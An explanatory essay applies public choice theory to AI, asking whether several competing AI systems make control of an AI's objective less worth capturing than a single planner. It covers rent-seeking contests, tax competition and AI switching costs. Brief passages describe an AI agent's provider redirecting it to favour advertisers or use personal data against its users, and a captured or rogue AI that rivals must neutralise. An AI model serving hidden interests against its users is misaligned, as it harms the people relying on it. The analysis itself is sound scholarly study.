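# Many competing AI systems or a single AI planner: does rivalry make control less worth capturing?

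## What is the prize, and who says rivalry would shrink it?

Public choice theory is a branch of economics that assumes people mostly pursue their own interests in politics, as economists usually assume they do in markets. Much of it concerns what happens when people spend money to win valuable favours from a government. In recent years a few economists and lawyers have applied similar reasoning to AI. If one AI system set policy or allocated resources for a whole society, control of that system would be worth a great deal, and interest groups would have reason to fight over it. Control of any one of several competing systems, which people could leave, might be worth much less.

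### A health budget with one set of weights

*Max* (Parson, 2020), a long thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, mentions Britain's National Health Service as something an AI might also run. Suppose an AI divides the service's budget of £200 billion a year among many areas of care. (The figures are invented.) Each area has a weight *w*, the weights add up to one, and the AI chooses each area's spending *x* to make the sum of *w* log *x* as large as possible. The logarithm represents diminishing returns, meaning that each extra pound in an area does less good than the one before. The best plan gives each area a share of the money equal to its weight, so cancer care, with a weight of 0.10, gets £20 billion. If someone raises that weight to 0.11 and lowers the others slightly to make room, cancer care gets £2 billion more a year without Parliament passing a law.

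The weights are part of the system's objective, which is what its builders or operators have it pursue, including whose interests it considers and how heavily. Suppose the extra £2 billion goes to makers of cancer drugs, and producing the extra drugs costs them £0.5 billion, including an ordinary return on their capital. The remaining £1.5 billion is rent, meaning income beyond what it takes to keep a resource in its present use. The firms would profit from the change if they paid anything less than £1.5 billion a year for it. Any money they spend to get it, whether on lobbyists or on jobs for retiring officials, is rent-seeking, because it obtains a rent and produces nothing. If they get the system or its overseer to serve their own purposes, they have captured it.

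The prize is the total value, in money or influence, of controlling the objective. It is bigger than any one industry's rent, and here it includes the weight given to every disease, region and age group. Patients who dislike the result might look for an exit, meaning another provider or jurisdiction. A single planner is one AI system (or one body running it) whose objective governs decisions for the whole society, so under it patients have little choice short of emigrating. Under plurality, they could choose among several AI systems with different controllers and objectives.

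The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks that arguments about AI too often overlook the choice of objective. He argues in a policy brief that people usually object to an AI application because they disagree with its objective, and seldom because the system failed to achieve it. He adds that, in practice, the people who control the inputs AI needs choose the objective.

### Why benevolence is a bad assumption

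Economists did not count the cost of such fights until the late 1960s. Studies of monopolies and tariffs, both of which economists opposed, kept finding that they cost society very little. Gordon Tullock's 1967 paper, *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft*, offered a reason to think these estimates were too low. The usual method counted only the purchases people didn't make because of a monopolist's high price. It treated the monopolist's extra profit as a transfer from customers to owners, with no loss to society as a whole. But people will spend real resources to win or keep such a profit. *Rent Seeking* (Hillman and Long, 2017) uses theft to explain the point. Stolen money changes hands, but the time and effort that every would-be thief puts into planning are gone before anyone knows which thief will succeed. According to The New Zealand Initiative's *The father of public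 choice*, the *American Economic Review* had rejected Tullock's paper, judging its point valid but not a significant contribution to theory.

Anne Krueger named this activity rent-seeking in 1974. *The Political Economy of the Rent-Seeking Society* looked at countries that rationed imports by licence. Some governments shared out licences for industrial inputs in proportion to each firm's capacity, so firms had reason to build plant they did not need in order to qualify for more. Licences for consumer goods often went out in proportion to applications, which drew too many undersized importers into the trade. Where officials decided case by case, firms could set up in the capital, pay bribes or hire the officials' relatives. Krueger pointed out that bribes waste resources as well as transferring money, because they make government posts more attractive, and people then spend years on degrees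 or stay unemployed while they wait to get one.

The first two of those schemes need no corrupt official, because the damage comes from a fixed formula. An incorruptible machine therefore might not end rent-seeking. If an AI strictly followed a rule that funded hospitals by their number of beds, hospitals would add beds to get more funding.

Krueger estimated that rents were worth 7.3% of India's national income in 1964, and that rents from import licences alone were worth about 15% of Turkey's national product in 1968. These figures measure the value of the rents, not what people spent pursuing them. Krueger inferred that spending from the size of the rents, reasoning that it would have been surprising if nobody competed for so much. Hillman and Long report that Tullock himself later noticed that people seem to spend a good deal less on rent-seeking than this reasoning predicts.

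James Buchanan, who won the 1986 Nobel prize in economics, supplied the more general rule, which he took from the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell. In a passage reprinted by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas (2003), Buchanan recalled Wicksell's warning to economists to stop acting "as if government were a benevolent despot". That advice is the source of the working assumption of public choice, which Buchanan (2003), in *Politics Without Romance*, described as a research programme rather than a discipline. The foreword to *The Power to Tax*, Buchanan's book with Geoffrey Brennan (on Econlib), explains that a theory of taxation needs an explicit model of politics in which politicians have the same kinds of motive as taxpayers. Brennan and Buchanan rejected the benevolent despot even as a convenient simplification. In *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis*, a chapter from another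 of their books (also on Econlib), they likened assuming such a despot to imagining undiscovered stores of resources and energy.

All of this can be true even if the AI is unselfish and carries out its instructions perfectly, because the people who write the instructions, pick the training data and check the results have careers, employers and causes of their own.

Friedrich Hayek objected to planning for a different reason, which is that the knowledge a planner needs is scattered among millions of people. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* that AI weakens this objection by turning local know-how into data that a centre can store and process. The public choice objection still applies however far this goes, because somebody would have to set the objective even for a planner that knew everything.

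### The best case for one planner

Parson, a legal scholar at UCLA, imagines a planner called Max with unlimited computing power and asks what it could do better than markets. He sees two advantages. Max could charge for side effects that market prices leave out, such as pollution, and reward neglected benefits, such as those of nursing and teaching. It could also remove market power, and with it most of the reason for rent-seeking. Max would aim directly at good results, whereas a market produces them, when it does, as a by-product of private decisions.

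Parson considers three designs. "Quantity Max" tells every firm what to use and what to make, as Soviet planners did. Parson rejects it because managers would still hide information and serve themselves. "Price Max" sets all prices and leaves firms to organise their own work, but it has to gather the information that markets already produce. He prefers "Pigovian Max", named after the Pigovian tax, a charge equal to the harm that an activity does to outsiders. Buyers and sellers agree on a price as they do now, and Max then adds a tax or a subsidy, which both sides see before they commit. If a farmer and a supplier agree on £100 for a load of fertiliser, and the run-off will do £30 of damage downstream, the farmer pays £130.

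Pigovian Max deals with rents in much the same way. Firms have too many methods of shutting out competitors for a regulator to police each one, so Parson has Max target the rent itself, which shows up in a firm's internal accounts, and adjust prices until most of it is gone. The estimate need not be exact, because a firm that expects to lose nearly all of the extra profit has little reason to lobby for it. Where one large producer is cheapest, as with a utility network, it can stay large and lose only the excess profit. Patents are harder because society grants those rents on purpose to encourage invention, so Parson would have Max pay inventors through wages, prizes or premiums. Parson also suggests that Max might be able to levy a tax that discourages no trade. If Max knew the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would take, it could tax the difference without preventing the sale.

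This is a serious case, and competition does not answer all of it. A system that has to please its own customers has no obvious reason to charge them for damage to somebody else's river. Pigovian Max also leaves firms, shops and wage bargaining in place, so the usual complaints about command economies mostly don't apply to it, though a single objective still guides the price adjustments.

Parson acknowledges that the process of setting that objective would be "a concentrated opportunity for rent-seeking that overwhelms all others". Someone who could influence Max's decisions even slightly might become enormously rich or reshape society as they liked, and Max's apparent neutrality could hide it. Max would therefore eliminate rents across many markets only if nobody had already captured Max.

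Parson's main safeguard is to limit the political choice to a few broad settings. Legislators, voters or citizens' juries would set about four numbers: how much to favour the worse off, how to weigh the future against the present, how cautious to be about risk, and how to trade material consumption against things like the environment. A drug company would gain little from influencing a national discount rate. But Parson admits that many technical and opaque steps lie between those numbers and Max's daily operations, and that plenty of people would like quiet influence over those steps. In the health service, the company would try to influence whoever estimates how many years of life its product adds. Such influence is worth more when Max's decisions are more detailed, and some of the benefits Parson describes, including the painless tax, depend on Max judging each transaction separately.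 He can offer only vigilance, transparency and a right of appeal as protection.

### Who has argued for rivalry between AI systems

Those who argue that several AI systems would be safer than one do not all mean the same thing.

In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023), the economist Robin Hanson answered people who expect AI to escape human control. He thought the likeliest future was a lawful capitalism in which many organisations supply many AIs, and law and competition push them to give customers more of what they want than the alternatives do. He thought firms would sometimes cheat customers in ways the customers could not see, but only rarely. His argument relies on customers being able to go elsewhere, and so assumes that the best AI in each area has many competitors of similar ability. The legal scholars Narechania and Sitaraman (2023), by contrast, described layers of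 AI production that were already monopolies or oligopolies, and warned of political as well as economic harm. They wanted rules in advance because they expected antitrust suits after the fact to work less well. Like Hanson, they favour competition, but they deny that the market will supply it unaided.

Maskara's *Developing safer AI* (2025) comes closest to the worry about capture. Maskara objects to the proposal for one all-powerful, benevolent AI acting as humanity's "nanny", because such a system would have to stay benevolent for ever and a rogue actor could capture it. Maskara proposes instead that each country, out of self-interest, use regulation and subsidies to promote competing AI technologies. American authorities could use the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, to limit the domain of any one system. The systems would also be technically incompatible and largely cut off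 from one another across borders, so that many strong ones remain available to find and neutralise one that goes wrong. Maskara argues that any rational person or machine would then think twice about trying to take control. This is a theory of deterrence, closer to an argument about the balance of power than to one about lobbying, and such deterrence would matter little to a drug company seeking a slightly higher weight.

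The economist Pierre Lemieux considered replacing the whole state with an AI in an October 2024 post on Econlib. He allowed that a machine might well control budgets better than governments do. His objection was that democracy, when it works, lets voters throw out rulers who harm a large majority, and an AI government could hardly offer that. Nor did he want governments to take charge of AI development, which he compared to appointing a wolf to guard the sheep against the wolf. His argument for leaving AI to free competition, though, is mostly Hayek's, that market prices carry more information than politics does. Lemieux never says that competition would make control of an AI less worth having. (He also leans on the claim that AI was dumber than a cat, which has aged badly, but the point about voters stands without it.)

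### Three claims that can come apart

"Rivalry makes capture less attractive" can mean at least three things. To distinguish them, suppose full control of the health system's objective is worth £12 billion a year, and the government replaces the one system with four, each under its own controller.

One claim is that rivalry divides the prize. Whoever captures one of four equal systems gets £3 billion instead of £12 billion. This only requires the systems to have separate controllers and objectives; patients don't need to be able to choose between them. If the four systems serve four regions and nobody can switch, the prizes still add up to £12 billion. Whether four smaller fights use up less money than one big fight depends on the rules of the contest.

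A stronger claim is that rivalry shrinks the total. The four prizes might then add up to £5 billion, because a controller who distorts the objective too far loses patients to the other three. This happens only if patients can switch easily enough to do so. The prize can also shrink without being divided. A single planner would be worth less to capture if patients could take their share of the budget to a private doctor, or if its controllers could change only Parson's four numbers.

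The remaining claim, the closest to Maskara's, is that rivalry raises the price of capturing everything, because anyone who wants the full £12 billion now has to win over four controllers. But the price can also rise without rivalry. Hillman and Long observe that a rent-seeker in an autocracy need persuade only the ruler or someone close to the ruler, while in a democracy the same favour may require persuading whole committees. Putting a large committee in charge of a single planner would likewise raise the price and leave the prize at £12 billion. Rivalry can even lower the price. If capturing one closely watched national system costs £2 billion, and capturing each of four poorly watched regional ones costs £0.3 billion, capturing the whole country through the regional systems costs £1.2 billion.

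## Does dividing a prize reduce the money spent fighting over it?

If capturing one of four health systems is worth £3 billion instead of £12 billion, lobbyists will presumably spend less on each one. It is harder to say whether they will spend less in total. Economists usually approach the problem with a lottery-like model that Tullock published in 1980. Each pound a contestant spends buys one non-refundable ticket, so a contestant who accounts for a third of all spending has a one-in-three chance of winning.

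### The lottery contest

Suppose *n* contestants all value the prize at *V*. One of them spends *x* and the others spend *Y* between them, so this contestant expects a profit of *Vx*/(*x* + *Y*) − *x*. An extra pound of spending raises the expected winnings by *VY*/(*x* + *Y*)², and it is worth spending as long as that comes to more than a pound. In equilibrium, where no contestant can gain by changing only their own spending, the last pound brings back exactly a pound. The contestants are identical, so each spends the same amount and *Y* equals (*n* − 1)*x*. The condition then becomes

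*V*(*n* − 1)/(*n*²*x*) = 1, which gives *x* = (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*².

All *n* contestants together spend (*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, and each expects a profit of *V*/*n*². The share of the prize's value that contestants spend trying to win it, called the dissipation, is therefore (*n* − 1)/*n*. It is 50% with two contestants and 90% with ten (Hillman and Ursprung, 2016, *Where are the Rent Seekers?*). The contestants would all be better off if they agreed to halve their spending, because their chances of winning would stay the same, but each would then have a reason to break the agreement.

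Corchón's *The theory of contests* covers a version of this contest that raises each contestant's spending to a power *r* before calculating the chances of winning. For values of *r* up to 1, total spending is *r*(*n* − 1)*V*/*n*, so contestants spend less when money has a weaker effect on the outcome. If *r* grows without limit, the biggest spender always wins, and total spending equals the value of the prize on average, even with only two contestants. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) finds that total spending comes very close to the value of the prize when five to ten contestants move one after another, but takes a very large number of contestants to get that close when they move simultaneously.

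### One prize of 100 or five of 20

If four contestants compete for a prize of 100, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75. If the prize is split into five prizes of 20 and the same four contestants compete for all of them, each contestant spends 3.75 per prize. That comes to 15 per prize and 75 in total. Dividing the prize doesn't reduce total spending here, because the formula calculates spending by multiplying the prize by a fraction that depends on the number of contestants.

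Spending does fall if fewer contestants turn up. With only two in each small contest, each contest draws 10 and the total is 50. (This depends on the lottery. If the biggest spender always won, two contestants would spend 20 on average in each contest and 100 overall.)

Total spending falls much further if rivalry also makes each prize smaller, as it might where users can leave. If each of the five prizes shrinks from 20 to 4 and all four contestants still fight over every one, they spend 3 on each, or 15 in total. They still spend 75% of what is at stake, but the stakes are only a fifth as large. In this model, what matters is how many lobbies fight over each AI system and how much that system is worth to them, not the number of systems in itself.

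### What breaks the proportion

Small prizes might attract fewer contestants if entering a contest has a fixed cost. Suppose a lobby must pay 4.5 to take part, perhaps to hire people who understand how the AI system sets its weights. Four contestants will enter for a prize of 100, because each expects to make 6.25 before the fee, and a fifth would reduce that to 4. Only two will enter for a prize of 20, because each expects to make 5 before the fee, and a third would reduce that to about 2.2. Splitting the prize of 100 into five prizes of 20 therefore cuts total spending, excluding entry fees, from 75 to 50.

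But the entry fees are spending too. With one big prize they add 18, for a total of 93. With five small prizes they add 45, for a total of 95, so the saving disappears. *Dissipation in Rent-Seeking Contests with Entry Costs* (Cornes and Hartley, 2002) proves more generally that when fees are small, the fees and the later spending together use up almost the whole prize. With larger fees, dividing the prize can still save money. If the fee were 6, the big contest would still attract four contestants and cost 99 in all, while each small one would attract a single contestant and the five together would cost little more than 30. This saving is not very reassuring, though, because a lobby with no opponent captures its system for little more than the entry fee.

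Dividing a prize can also increase spending, if control of the whole is worth more than the sum of its parts. Suppose five AI systems advise a government that always follows the majority, and whichever of two rival lobbies captures at least three systems wins a prize of 100. If each system were instead a separate prize of 20, the lobbies would spend 50 in all. Under majority rule, a system affects the outcome only when the other four split two against two, which happens with probability 3/8 between equal rivals, but it then decides who gets the full 100. Each system is therefore worth 37.5 to a lobby, and the two lobbies together spend half of that on each system, or 93.75 in all. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) provides the formula behind this calculation.

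*Equilibrium Architecture in Multi-Battle Contests with Count-Dependent Prizes* (Kuang and Lu, 2026) gets the same total for six systems when the lobbies split the prize after a three-three tie. With seven systems, the formula would have each lobby spend 35/64 of the prize for an even chance of winning it. Each would lose money on average, so the lobbies randomise their spending instead. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) reports that spending stays below the value of the prize when the lobbies fight over the systems one at a time, but the upper limit on spending gets closer to the full prize as the minimum number of battles needed to settle the contest grows.

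Another exception arises when there are as many prizes as contestants. *Benefits to the Majority From Universal Service* (Glazer and Proost, 2016) models an agency that gives prizes to the highest spenders, with no more than one prize each. Each winner pays what a prize is worth to the loser who values it most. If four equal contestants compete for three prizes of 33.3, the winners pay 33.3 each and together spend the whole 100. If the agency divides the same 100 into four prizes of 25, every contestant wins one without needing to spend anything.

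The reduction in spending depends on limiting each contestant to one prize. In the earlier example, four contestants competing for five prizes still spent 75, because any of them could win all five. A drug company can likewise lobby every AI system in the country, so adding more systems would not by itself have the effect Glazer and Proost describe. Reserving a share for every interest group might, but it would end the fighting by giving every group a rent that somebody would still have to pay for. Glazer and Proost think a wish to avoid such fights may help explain why governments provide some services almost everywhere. They cite studies that found about 30% too many stops along a bus route in Portland, Oregon, and about 100% too many in Boston.

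### Several winners

Lobbies often want different favours, such as a tariff for one industry and a subsidy for another, and a government can grant more than one of them. Leppälä (2021), in *A partially exclusive rent-seeking contest*, models a policymaker who rewards every group whose lobbying comes within a set fraction of the best. Each group seeks its own rent, and that rent stays the same size however many groups win. For four groups that each seek a rent of 100, Leppälä's formula gives these results:

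| Expected number of winners | Rents awarded | Total spending | Dissipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 75 | 75% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 50% |
| 3 | 300 | 75 | 25% |
| 4 | 400 | about 0 | about 0% |

Spending peaks when half the groups can expect to win. With fewer winners, some groups' efforts look hopeless and they cut back, and with more winners, a small effort is enough. Sorting the groups into separate contests doesn't reduce spending if the expected number of winners stays the same. Two pairs of groups, with one winner in each pair, spend 50 per pair, or 100 in all, the same as four groups in a single contest with two winners.

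Dissipation is a poor measure of waste in these cases because it expresses spending as a share of the prizes' total value. When the number of winners rises from one to two, dissipation falls from 75% to 50%, but the groups waste a third more money. When rivalry shrank the five prizes from 20 to 4 each, dissipation stayed at 75% even though spending fell from 75 to 15. A comparison between a single planner and several rival systems should therefore use total spending and check whether the rivals are sharing out the old prize or creating new ones. Four regional health systems would be creating new prizes if each could grant a favour as large as the national system's.

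### Why is there so little lobbying?

Economists call the low spending that puzzled Tullock the Tullock paradox. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003) give examples in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* The American sugar industry contributed about $192,000 to campaigns in 1985, the year Congress voted to keep a sugar subsidy worth more than $5 billion over five years. Defence firms and their staff gave $13.2 million in 2000, when the government spent about $134 billion on defence contracts.

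These comparisons somewhat overstate the gap between the prize and the spending. Most of the $134 billion paid for equipment and services, so the rent was much smaller, and campaign contributions do not include what firms pay their lobbyists. Still, legal limits on donations do not explain the gap. Companies and unions give through political action committees, and only 4% of those committees' contributions to congressional candidates came near the $10,000 limit. About 40% of the 500 largest American companies had no such committee.

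Ansolabehere and colleagues think donors give little because donations have little effect. They reviewed nearly 40 studies of how members of Congress vote, and in about three-quarters of the tests contributions either had no statistically significant effect or seemed to do the opposite of what donors wanted. In their own analysis of a business lobby's scorecard, which rates members from 0 to 100, an extra $60,000 from companies moved a member's score by at most 2 points, whereas replacing the member with one from the other party moved it by more than 30. The small effect of money disappeared when they compared each member only with their own record in other years. They conclude that most political giving resembles giving to charity, with some 21 million people contributing an average of $115. If they are right, the sugar industry's $192,000 may have bought less than it appears to have.

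Tullock had two explanations of his own, which Hillman and Ursprung endorse. One is that voters punish obvious favours, so politicians have to hide them. A government that wants to help bus drivers may keep nearly empty routes running instead of openly raising their pay. Much of the public money then goes on running the buses, and the drivers compete only for the smaller part that reaches them.

The other explanation is free-riding. Suppose two industries of ten firms each are fighting over a rule that would be worth 10 to every firm on the winning side, and so 100 to either industry. Two individual companies competing for a prize of 100 would spend 50 in total. Hillman and Ursprung's formula implies that the two industries would spend only 5 in total, because each firm weighs its spending against its own gain of 10 and hopes the others will pay.

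Unequal contestants may also explain some of the gap. If one of two rivals gets nine times as much influence for each pound, the formula in Cornes and Hartley implies that together they spend 18% of the prize, instead of the 50% that equal rivals would spend. But this effect fades in large contests, where the most efficient type of contestant does nearly all the spending.

People in laboratory experiments usually spend more than the theory predicts. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2020), in *Rent dissipation in share contests*, cite one experiment in which they spent about 30% more. They suggest that the size of the prize explains the difference. If each extra pound matters less as winnings grow, people will spend more, relative to the prize, when fighting over small sums than over large ones.

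Dividing a prize could increase total spending if each extra dollar of winnings matters less to contestants than the one before. For example, if the value of winnings rises with their square root, five separate groups of contestants, each fighting over a fifth of the prize, will together spend about 2.2 times as much as one group fighting over all of it. This seems more likely to apply to individuals than to large companies, which care about the last million of profit nearly as much as the first. The model in *Success functions in large contests* (2024) implies the opposite. In it, the cost of effort rises with the square of the effort, and contestants spend a larger share of the prize when the prize is bigger. Under that formula, contestants in five separate contests, each over a fifth of the prize, would together spend a fifth as much as those in one contest over the whole.

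### Predicting the fight over an AI objective

With four contestants, the lottery formula predicts that lobbies would spend £9 billion a year to control a health objective worth £12 billion. The American evidence doesn't support a figure anywhere near that, so the formula is unsuitable for forecasting how much companies will spend on influencing AI. It is more useful for comparisons. If lobbies spent only 1% of any prize, dividing the £12 billion among four systems would still save nothing, and halving its total value would still halve the spending.

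The low figures also come from a legislature whose members need votes. Hillman and Ursprung argue that Tullock's restraints apply much less in autocracies, where individuals can seek favours for themselves from the ruler and nobody has to hide the results. An AI planner could resemble either setting. If a parliament debated Parson's few broad settings in public, members would have to answer to voters, and any industry that wanted a change would have to persuade its own firms to share the cost. An unelected technical team adjusting the estimated benefit of one company's drug would not answer to voters, and the company would have no free-riders to worry about because it would get the whole gain. So the American record is a better guide to spending on the broad settings than on the small technical ones.

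Capture would still do harm if little were spent on it. American consumers paid sugar producers and processors about $1.1 billion a year between 1989 and 1991, and they would have paid the same if the industry had spent a thousand times as much on lobbying Congress. If a drug company could change a weight in the health system's objective for very little money, the lobbying would waste almost nothing, but patients would still lose the treatment that the misdirected money could have bought.

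## When does the freedom to leave remove the rent?

Rivalry between AI systems reduces lobbying most reliably when it makes control of a system less valuable. The main reason to expect this effect is that people could leave a bad system. Brennan and Buchanan made the same argument about governments in *The Power to Tax* (1980). In chapter 9, they examine how much a greedy government can take from people who are free to move to a neighboring jurisdiction.

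### A government that wants only the surplus

Brennan and Buchanan assume the worst about the government, which they call Leviathan. It collects revenue *R*, spends an amount *G* on public services, and keeps the difference as a surplus, *S* = *R* − *G*. If it must spend a fixed share *a* of its revenue on services, then *G* = *aR* and

*S* = (1 − *a*)*R*.

A region that raises £10 billion and must spend 70% of it on services keeps £3 billion. With *a* fixed, the government can increase its surplus only by raising more revenue, so it taxes as heavily as it can.

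Now suppose that people can move. Brennan and Buchanan begin with an extreme case that economists associate with Charles Tiebout, in which there are many governments, moving costs nothing, and nobody prefers one place to another or earns more there. Suppose each resident pays £1,000 for services that cost £700 to provide. A neighbouring government, just as greedy, can offer the same services for £900 and attract everyone, because a surplus of £200 a head is better than none. Another then offers £800, and the bidding continues until the tax falls to £700, which leaves no surplus. Competition has pushed *a* up to 1 without making the governments any less greedy.

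The surplus can also vanish because *R* falls to zero. Some services benefit the whole country whether or not a particular person pays for them. A region that taxed its residents to provide one would lose them all to regions where they could get it without paying. No region therefore provides the service, so people escape exploitation but go without it. Brennan and Buchanan think one cannot tell from theory alone whether this is worse than having a central government provide the service and keep a surplus.

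If regions can exclude outsiders from such a service, and serving everyone costs no more than serving a few, the whole population ends up in one region because that spreads the cost over the most people. That region's government still can't keep a surplus, because another government could offer everyone better terms and they would all leave at once. A government may therefore have no rent to capture even when everyone in the country lives in its region.

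### Beaches, oil and the cost of moving

Most people do have reasons to stay where they are. A locational rent is a benefit of being in a particular place that a person would lose by moving, such as a sunny beach or a well-paid job in an oil field. If that benefit is worth £200 a year to a resident, the government can charge up to £900 for the £700 of services before the resident would gain by leaving. Governments of the most attractive regions can therefore exploit their residents the most, while those of regions that Brennan and Buchanan call "pedestrian" may be unable to exploit theirs at all.

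The expense of moving has the same effect, and so does reluctance to leave a place. Brennan and Buchanan give the example of a woman who hardly cares which of two Florida counties she lives in but would hate to leave Florida. They therefore favour many small jurisdictions close together, whose governments would also find it harder to collude.

The same reasoning puts a rough limit on the prize in the health example. If full control of the objective is worth £12 billion a year and there are 60 million patients, the controller gains £200 a year from each. Suppose that switching to a rival system costs a patient the equivalent of £50 a year, and that at least one rival treats newcomers honestly. The controllers can then take no more than £50 per patient, or £3 billion a year. If switching costs £200 or more, the freedom to leave doesn't reduce the prize.

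Brennan and Buchanan would leave defence, internal security and the enforcement of rights and contracts, which they call the protective state, undivided in the hands of the central government. If each region were fully sovereign, regions might fight one another or close their borders to trade and migration, which would stop people from leaving. Competition between regions therefore depends on a government above them that keeps the borders open. But nobody can escape that central government by moving within the country, so Brennan and Buchanan want the constitution to restrict it to a narrow tax that covers the cost of protection.

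### Swiss towns with two kinds of government

Economists have often found that taxes are lower where there are more jurisdictions. Brennan and Buchanan's theory could explain this, but so could well-meaning governments cutting taxes to attract residents, which might leave too little money for services people want. Brülhart and Jametti (2019), in *Does tax competition tame the Leviathan?*, looked for a way to tell the two explanations apart.

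The theory starts from two side effects of a town's tax. When a town raises its rate, some people and income move to neighbouring towns, which benefit, so a town that ignores this benefit will tax too little. The higher rate also reduces the income that the canton, the level of government above the town, can tax, and ignoring that loss leads the town to tax too much. Smaller towns bear less of either effect themselves, so they ignore more of both. If small, benevolent towns tax more than large ones, the push towards overtaxing must be stronger, and taxes are already too high. Anything that lowers them in greedier towns then helps the residents.

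Brülhart and Jametti collected data on income tax rates in 365 municipalities across 22 cantons between 1990 and 2009. They couldn't observe benevolence, so they used direct democracy as a proxy. In 256 municipalities, citizens set taxes at town meetings by a show of hands. In 93, elected executives set them, though 43 of those had to put larger fiscal decisions to a referendum. The other 16 changed systems during the period. In their main comparison, they class towns with meetings or compulsory referendums as relatively benevolent and the rest as possible Leviathans. They measure a town's smallness by the percentage of the canton's population living elsewhere.

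A 1% increase in smallness was associated with a tax rate about 0.40% higher in the more benevolent towns and about 0.02% lower in the greedier ones. A simpler version of the analysis gives a rise of 0.76% and a fall of 0.14%. The estimates for the two kinds of town have opposite signs, as the theory predicts, but neither fall is statistically distinguishable from zero. The evidence that the two kinds of town respond differently is stronger than the evidence that competition lowers taxes in the greedier ones.

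The estimates also imply that giving the tax decision to a less accountable government raises the rate by about 3% in a town with 3% of its canton's people, and by about 25% in a town with 37%. This is roughly what Brennan and Buchanan would expect, since residents of the second town have fewer places to go without leaving the canton.

Direct democracy is an imperfect proxy. Brülhart and Jametti cite research on Swedish municipalities after 1919, where town meetings often let local elites take control and led to less welfare spending than elected councils did. The economists who studied Sweden attributed this mainly to the hierarchical farming communities of the time, and Brülhart and Jametti think such elite control is much less likely in modern Switzerland.

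In their theory, dividing a country among more governments always makes citizens worse off if those governments are purely benevolent, but it can help if they are after revenue. The case for rivalry between AI systems likewise depends on who would control them. Parson's Pigovian Max would charge a farmer £30 for damage to a river. If several such systems competed for farmers, each would have a reason to charge less than £30, which would be harmful if the original charge had been honest. But if Max's controllers had raised the charge to £50 and kept the extra £20, competition would push it back towards £30, and perhaps below.

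The American evidence is mixed. In *Local Governments and Economic Freedom*, Millsap, Hobbs and Stansel counted the general-purpose local governments in each metropolitan area, adjusted for land and population, and compared the result with an index of economic freedom. Areas with more competing governments had freer labour markets, but the relationship with taxes and government spending, which are closer to what Brennan and Buchanan had in mind, was weak. The Mercatus Center's summary of the paper reports that the expected pattern, including lower taxes, appears in the Northeast and Midwest but not in the South or West.

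Southern states have traditionally concentrated local government in counties, and western local governments cover large areas. People there may have to move farther to reach another jurisdiction, which would fit the theory, but the study doesn't establish why the regions differ. Lower taxes also don't show that residents are better off, which is the problem the Swiss study tried to solve.

### What keeps a user with an AI provider

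Switching costs, meaning the money, time or data that a user loses by changing provider, take the place of locational rents for AI users. A user may have to leave behind years of conversations. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) points out that someone who changes assistants has to explain their preferences again and may lose a record of intimate matters, so the loss is partly emotional.

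Some people are very attached to a particular model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) analyses posts from Keep4o, a movement of users who objected to losing OpenAI's GPT-4o. About 48% of the reasons they gave concerned trust and continuity, the model's style and quality, or the support and history they had built up with it. Another 17% concerned the lack of an equivalent alternative. People who join such a campaign are presumably more attached than most, but they resemble Brennan and Buchanan's resident who simply prefers to live in a particular place.

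Someone who switches personal agents, which act for users as well as answer questions, would also have to move their connected accounts. *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse* (Parvez, 2026) reports that both agents can access emails, logins and calendars. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) lists 29 Google products that the company can tie to its assistant, including Gmail, Maps and Android. Colville thinks companies would treat users better if users could switch agents easily. If they can't, a company could collect a rent by changing whom its agent serves. It could charge merchants high commissions, favour advertisers in the agent's choices, or use personal data to set each customer's price.

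Companies that build products on a model find it hard to switch for a different reason, which is that their staff learn how to adapt that particular model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models a provider that knows this and expects a rival to arrive later. If its customers learn little that is specific to its model, the provider charges a high fee and lets them go when the rival appears. If they learn more, it restricts the information and tools that would also make the rival's model easier to adopt. If they learn a great deal, it charges a low fee at first, so that they use the model more and find it harder to leave. Unlike a region that attracts people with its sunshine, an AI provider can therefore create some of the attachment from which it later profits.

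Openness rules can therefore do harm. In the same model, requiring full openness can prevent a provider from keeping customers, and the provider then drops the low introductory fee and charges more from the start. The harm can disappear if customers can take their experience with them to the rival's AI model.

*How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* describes a newer problem for software developers. Long-running agents increasingly depend on memory and working environments that the provider holds, so replacing the model may mean rebuilding much of the system around it. In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) recommend open protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, to let this information move between companies.

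Rivals also have a reason to make switching easier. Google's *Make the switch* (2026) announced tools for bringing memories and chat history from other assistants into Gemini. Moving a full chat history can take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*. Tom's Guide's *You can move your ChatGPT memory to Claude in 60 seconds* describes a quicker method, in which the user asks the old assistant to list everything it has stored about them and pastes the answer into Anthropic's Claude. With either method, users still have to reconnect their accounts, and companies still have to retrain their staff.

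An agent can also give users control of its memory from the start. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, stores memory and preferences on the user's device and manages email and calendar connections there. Tech Policy Press' *OpenClaw shows AI agents don't need to be vertically integrated* explains that users can change the underlying model with a one-line command. So lock-in is partly a design choice, and a law could limit it. A right to take one's data elsewhere would make it easier for AI users to leave a provider, roughly as open borders make it easier for residents to leave a state in Brennan and Buchanan's federation.

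### How many people switch?

Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, surveyed active users of AI assistants in late 2025 and found that 82% of the 170 who gave complete answers used at least two. They conclude that switching costs are negligible. But they recruited largely through technology forums, and using a second assistant now and then is much easier than giving up the first.

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) is a better guide to ordinary users. In a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American users, weighted to match the AI-using population, four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% had different main assistants for different tasks. The others may still be able to leave, but they would have more to set up elsewhere.

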